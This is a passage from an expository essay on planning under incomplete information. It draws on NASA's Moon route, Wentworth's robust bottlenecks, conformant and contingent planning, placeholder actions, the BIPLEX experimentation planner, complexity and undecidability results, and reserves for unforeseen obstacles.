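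NASA made its commitments in stages, but it did not wait for proof. American astronauts first brought two spacecraft together in orbit in December 1965, more than three years after NASA had chosen a route to the Moon that depended on this maneuver. What NASA knew in 1961 is better evidence that its commitment was reasonable than the successful landing in 1969, since a reckless commitment can also succeed. NASA could already list the main problems, calculate what each route required, and keep more than one route open while it investigated.

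### Treating a plan as a prediction

In *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, Wentworth considers a researcher in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier but can't even list the main problems. The device would strengthen electrical signals using a solid material instead of a vacuum tube. Nobody had built one, the existing theories didn't work, and early attempts had failed for reasons nobody understood.

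Wentworth contrasts the researcher with a high-school student who wants to be a doctor. The student knows the steps (college, medical school, residency) and can work on each one. If the researcher wrote a similar list, some steps would probably be wrong, and effort spent on them might be wasted. He therefore advises treating the plan as a prediction of how the work might go, and committing instead to *robust bottlenecks*, problems that would get in the way of many different plans.

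For the amplifier, he would make sure he could build prototypes quickly from unusual materials and look for ways to see the electric fields and charges inside them. When a result surprised him, he would find out exactly what he had to control to reproduce it. He thinks this might have drawn attention to the purity of the material and the behaviour of its surfaces, both of which proved important. Bell Labs demonstrated the first working transistor in December 1947.

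Suppose the researcher can think of five approaches, each equally likely to be the one that works. A tool that helps with only one of them has a 20% chance of being useful, while a tool that helps with four has an 80% chance. The second tool is also more likely to help if the right approach is one the researcher hasn't thought of. NASA's early work on guidance and the crew capsule was useful for a similar reason, although NASA was choosing among routes it already understood fairly well.

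Wentworth reports using this method in his own research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He changed his mind about which goal to give such systems but kept most of his research programme, because he thought both goals required a better understanding of abstraction. Other researchers had started from different approaches and arrived at similar problems, which he takes as a sign of a robust bottleneck. Their agreement is weak evidence, because researchers who read each other's work may share the same mistake.

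The method also requires the researcher to recognise a bottleneck before he understands the field. A problem that blocks all five approaches he has thought of may not affect one he hasn't considered. Other people also find it harder to rely on a prediction than on a commitment. A laboratory working alone can easily change its expected route every month, but a company building parts for it needs to know which design to make.

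## Missing information and the limits of planning

An agent often has to choose a plan before it knows every fact the plan depends on. It can look for a plan that works whatever the facts are, prepare a branch for each thing it might observe, or assume the facts are favourable and check the assumption later.

### One car and three plans

Davis-Mendelow, Baier and McIlraith (2012), in *Making Reasonable Assumptions to Plan with Incomplete Information*, give the example of driving from home to the office without knowing whether the car's battery works. Suppose that fixing the battery takes the driver 30 minutes, testing it takes five, and it is dead one morning in 20. These are the delays under three plans:

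| Plan | Battery good | Battery dead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the battery without testing it, then drive | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| Test the battery, fix it if it is dead, then drive | 5 min | 35 min | 6.5 min |
| Assume the battery works, and fix it only if the engine won't start | 0 min | 30 min | 1.5 min |

Planning researchers call a plan *conformant* if it works without any observation, and *contingent* if it branches on what the agent observes. Here the assumption works best because turning the key tests the battery with no extra work, and the driver can still fix the battery afterwards. On a forest track with no tools, she would learn just as much by turning the key, but she would be stranded if the battery were dead. The best plan also depends on deadlines. If she has 20 minutes to spare before a meeting, fixing the battery without testing it makes her late every day,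 while the other two plans make her late one day in 20. If she tests the battery the evening before, she is never late.

A conformant plan can be wasteful. Davis-Mendelow and his colleagues imagine someone at work who can't find out whether the subway is running, so a plan that relies only on known facts might have them walk home. Sometimes no conformant plan exists. Suppose a silent electric car has one power button, which turns the car on if it is off and off if it is on. If the driver can't tell whether the car is on, no number of presses is sure to leave it on, because an even number works only if it was already on and an odd number only if it was off.

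A contingent plan needs an observation that arrives in time and a way to succeed after each possible result. It can also become very large. If ten parts of the car might be faulty, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of faults. The driver doesn't need a branch for each combination if she can test and repair one part at a time, since the branches rejoin after every repair. But if the repairs interfere with one another, she may need many separate plans.

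A planner that may assume anything can make a problem too easy, for example by assuming that the car is already at the office. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues therefore let the planner assume only facts on a list, and they discuss preferring plans that assume less. The puzzle players who believed an assumption because their plan needed it had no such restriction.

An assumption can also concern a later point in the plan, such as the motorway being clear when the driver reaches it. If actions have predictable results and nothing else changes the world, the planner can always translate such an assumption into one about the starting situation. The original is more useful to the driver because she can see from it when to check.

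Even an agent that knows all the facts at the start may not be able to predict what its actions will do. Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2023), in *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories*, describe a driver who may get a flat tyre on any stretch of road. If she does, she still reaches the next stop, but can go on only if it has a spare tyre. The shortest route has two stretches and no spare at the stop between them. A longer route has four stretches and a spare at every stop on the way.

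The short route is a *weak plan*, which works for some outcomes, while the long route is a *strong plan*, which works whatever happens. If each stretch has a 10% chance of causing a flat, the short route succeeds 90% of the time, since a flat on the last stretch doesn't matter. Banihashemi and colleagues extended their earlier work on sound abstraction to such cases. They proved that a strong abstract plan has a strong concrete version if the two levels match and the agent can always finish each abstract action, even though it can't control the outcome.

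### Leaving a step until the information arrives

In *Continual planning and acting in dynamic multiagent environments*, Brenner and Nebel (2009) consider a robot that must visit every room in an apartment. It has a map but doesn't know which doors are open, and it can see a room's doors only from inside it. In the worst case, the number of branches in a contingent plan grows exponentially with the number of doors. The robot can avoid this by planning part of the route, going to look, and then planning again.

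It still needs a reason to set off in a useful direction. Brenner and Nebel provide one with *assertions*, which are placeholder actions that can appear in a plan but that the robot never executes. An ordinary move from the hall to the kitchen requires an open door. The placeholder move requires only that the robot know whether the door is open. The robot uses it as follows:

1. The planner makes a plan that reaches the goal on paper: go to the hall, look at the door, then make the placeholder move into the kitchen.
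2. The robot goes to the hall and looks at the door.
3. It now knows whether the door is open, so the placeholder's condition holds. Under Brenner and Nebel's rules, the plan stops being valid at this point and the planner has to run again.
4. The planner replaces the placeholder with real actions, such as going through the open door or taking another route.

At the start, the robot knows that it will know whether the door is open, which is the kind of knowledge Moore required for later steps. After each action, it compares what it perceives with what it expected and replans if the rest of the plan no longer works.

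The person who writes the planning problem asserts that there will be a way to carry out a placeholder, without listing any. If every door to the kitchen is locked, the assertion is false, and the robot finds this out only by going to look. The robot usually loses a few minutes, but if a door can lock behind it, setting off with an unfinished plan may leave it trapped. Like Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's approach, the method is safest when the agent can undo its actions.

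One agent can also give a placeholder to another. The first agent asks for the result, and the second makes its own plan using what it knows. A traveller does this when he takes a taxi and leaves the route to the driver.

### Experiments as steps in a plan

The robot only has to find out which of two known possibilities is true, but an agent that knows of no action that would achieve its subgoal may have to try things to see what they do. Sarathy and Scheutz's *BIPLEX* proposes a planner that does this and illustrates it with a simulated kitchen.

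BIPLEX describes objects by their properties. An egg yolk, for example, is yellow, liquid and fatty. The program starts with a "plan sketch" that ignores which ingredients each recipe uses up, and fills in the details as it goes. If it needs an egg yolk and has none, it lists the combinations of available ingredients that together have all the yolk's properties, and tries them one by one. One example had 79 combinations. Mixing yogurt with oil produced nothing new, but mixing yogurt with applesauce produced an eggless batter that was yellow, liquid and fatty, so the program accepted it as a substitute.

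Sarathy and Scheutz acknowledge that it may seem strange to call this a success, since a batter is not an egg yolk. The program checks only the listed properties, so it can't tell whether a substitute will work in later steps. In another example, it replaced the yolk with watered-down applesauce and went on collecting ingredients, but it could not make egg batter with the applesauce and had to find a substitute for the batter itself.

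Sarathy and Scheutz list several other limitations:

- If a later step fails, the program doesn't go back and try a different substitute for the earlier one.
- It doesn't use the result of one trial to choose the next.
- It doesn't consider what a trial costs.
- It tries only ingredients that share a property with the target, so it would never melt ice with salt to get water.

The number of trials matters most outside a simulation, where each one can use up materials. A cook with one pot of yogurt can't try 79 mixtures, and should run an experiment only if what they would learn is worth more than the ingredients. The paper presents worked examples and leaves comparisons with other planners to future work, so it shows how a plan can include experiments but not how often those experiments would succeed.

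### How hard it is to tell whether a plan exists

Experiments would be less necessary if an agent could always calculate in advance whether it can reach a subgoal. Computer scientists have measured how hard this question is by how the time or memory needed to answer it grows with the number of facts and actions in the problem. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, added the last missing result for plans that must be certain to succeed:

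| What the agent faces | Complexity of deciding whether a plan exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Known starting point, predictable actions | PSPACE-complete | Moderate memory, but exponential time with every known method |
| Unpredictable actions, sees everything | EXP-complete | Exponential time |
| Uncertain situation, sees nothing | EXPSPACE-complete | Exponential memory |
| Uncertain situation, sees some things | 2-EXP-complete | Doubly exponential time |

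"Complete" means that the question is as hard as any in its class. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey by Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, points out that a plan may be exponentially long even with full information. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a stack of 20 discs takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Missing observations make it harder to judge whether a subgoal can be achieved, because the agent has to keep track of every state it might be in. Five yes-or-no facts give 2⁵ = 32 possible states, and the agent's uncertainty could cover any set of them. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such sets. A sixth fact doubles the number of states but squares the number of sets, to about 18 billion billion. If the agent can observe some facts, the steps in its plan may also have to depend on what it observes.

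Letting a planner make assumptions can remove the difficulty that missing information adds. Davis-Mendelow and colleagues proved that deciding whether a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete if the planner may assume none of the facts it is unsure of, but only PSPACE-complete, as with full information, if it may assume any of them. The answer is then less informative, because a plan only has to work for one possible version of the facts.

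### Questions that no program can always answer

In a *hierarchical task network*, or HTN, the planner starts with abstract tasks and uses listed recipes to break them into smaller ones, as in Nau's example of the experienced traveller. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) showed in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* that the question of whether the abstract tasks can be refined into any plan at all is *undecidable* in general. This means that no program can answer every instance of the question correctly in a finite time, however fast it runs.

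Two features of these networks together cause the problem. First, a recipe can contain the task it breaks down. For example, "get to Rome" might become "take a train to another city, then get to Rome", so the planner can apply the recipe any number of times. Second, the steps of different tasks can be interleaved. Fitting two such tasks together can be as hard as telling whether two grammars have a sentence in common, which no program can always do. A planner that tries longer and longer refinements will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may search forever if none does.

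According to *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), the question becomes decidable if no task can lead back to itself or if the steps always have a fixed order. Geier and Bercher (2011) showed in *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* that it is also decidable if the planner may freely add tasks that the recipes don't mention.

*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that planning with probabilities can also be undecidable. No program can always tell whether some plan has more than a given chance of success, such as 90%, when the agent can't fully observe its situation and may take any number of steps. The paper proves similar results for agents that collect rewards indefinitely, and shows that finding approximate answers can be undecidable too.

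Rintanen explains that a longer plan may have a higher chance of success, and that in general there is no limit on how long a plan might need to be to reach a 90% chance. Checking every plan of up to a million steps may therefore not settle whether a longer one would work. Whether a suitable plan exists becomes decidable if the plan must succeed with certainty, because the planner then needs to track only which states are possible, not how likely each one is, and there are finitely many sets of states.

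A deadline also makes the question decidable, because it leaves only finitely many plans to check. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* cites a 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the limit on the number of steps grows moderately with the size of the problem. The working definition of "achievable" includes a deadline, so this kind of undecidability doesn't affect it. But the planner may still have too many plans to check in the time it has.

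### What the limits imply about judging subgoals

No procedure can correctly determine, for every planning problem, whether the agent can reach its subgoal. Such a procedure could also determine whether any given task network has a plan, which is undecidable. Even when the question is decidable, a procedure that is always right may take longer than the agent has.

Any practical way of judging subgoals must therefore sometimes be wrong, sometimes give no answer, or work only on some kinds of problem. Its reliability depends on regularities in the problems it is used on. For example, *Locally Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Merlin, Parikh and colleagues, assumes that a robot can't see objects outside the range of its sensors but sees them fully once they are in range. The robot's plans must then pass through places from which it can see the objects it needs, and this known structure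 makes planning easier. Difficulty models also depend on regularities, which is why they become less accurate on problems unlike their training data.

These results concern the worst cases, so they do not show that ordinary subgoals are hard to judge. Rintanen's proofs use planning problems designed to imitate a computer, so that a plan exists only if the computer accepts its input. Getting to an airport, by contrast, takes a few steps, and thousands of people have already tried the several routes that work. The traveller can judge in seconds that he can get there, even if some artificial problem with the same number of facts is too hard for any computer to solve.

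Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every problem, but an agent may still be able to judge whether a particular subgoal can be achieved. Lindemann, for example, proved that squaring the circle with compass and straightedge is impossible.

### Obstacles that nobody has listed

All these methods and results depend on the planner having a complete list of what might be true and what might happen. Suppose that in the robot's model, a door is either open or closed, and the robot can always go through an open one. If someone has put a child gate across an open doorway, a contingent plan has no branch for it.

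The robot can still notice that something is wrong, because it expected to be in the kitchen but is in the hall. But according to its model, the door is open and the move should work, so under Brenner and Nebel's algorithm it would keep the step in its plan and try again. BIPLEX has a similar limit. If none of its combinations works, it gives up, although Sarathy and Scheutz suggest that this may be when an agent needs to consider a property it hasn't listed. They mention a puzzle in which the solver must work out which of three switches controls a light bulb in another room. People solve it by realising that a bulb stays warm for a while after it is switched off.

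Assigning probabilities to the listed outcomes doesn't cover these obstacles either. Suppose a traveller thinks there is a 90% chance that his train will be on time, an 8% chance that it will be late and a 2% chance that it will not run. These add up to 100%, so he has given no probability to an expired driving licence or a fire alarm at the terminal. He can add "something else" at 3% and reduce the other figures to match. This is a better forecast, but he can't work out from his list whether 3% is right, or what to do if something else happens.

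### Preparing for surprises

Spare time and money help with many obstacles that the agent hasn't thought of. A traveller who leaves an hour early may still catch his flight after a road closure, a long queue or a mistake about the terminal, even if he foresaw none of them.

Sharing one reserve across the whole plan is usually more efficient than giving each step its own. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of an unexpected one-hour delay. Giving every step a spare hour requires ten hours, but a shared reserve of three hours is enough 98.7% of the time. This saving depends on the delays being independent, so three hours won't be enough if a snowstorm delays every step.

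A reserve helps only if it is enough to remove the obstacle in time. An extra hour at the airport isn't enough to renew an expired licence, but an extra month at home probably is. Small early trials help because they can reveal an obstacle while the agent still has time to deal with it. If the traveller takes out his licence to enter its number when he books, he may notice that it has expired, even if he isn't looking for a problem.

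Trials are best at finding obstacles that are always there. A single practice trip will reveal a permanently closed station entrance. But if a problem occurs on one trip in ten, one practice trip will miss it 90% of the time, and even 30 trips will miss it about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). A trial can also miss problems that arise only during the real attempt, such as crowds just before Christmas.

The agent can also keep a record of how often similar plans ran into unforeseen problems. If 6 of a traveller's last 40 trips involved a problem he hadn't thought of, he can put the chance of one on his next trip at about 15%, without guessing what it will be. If an extra hour would have been enough on five of those six trips, he also has some idea of how much time to keep in reserve. The British guidance on rail projects sets reserves in a similar way.

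An agent can even use its record to estimate how much it has yet to see. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a traveller has recorded 60 delays and six causes appear only once, there is about a 10% chance that the next delay will have a new cause. The method assumes that future delays arise in the same way as past ones, so it is less useful for the traveller's first trip to a country with a different railway system.

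Rare disasters are the hardest to prepare for, because a few trials will probably miss them and a reserve may be too small to cover them. Even if none of 40 similar plans met a disaster, the true rate could still be about 7%, since at that rate 40 plans would have a 5% chance of all avoiding one. An agent that can't rule out such a loss can still limit the damage by staking less on the plan, for example by buying a refundable ticket or keeping some of its savings out of a new business.
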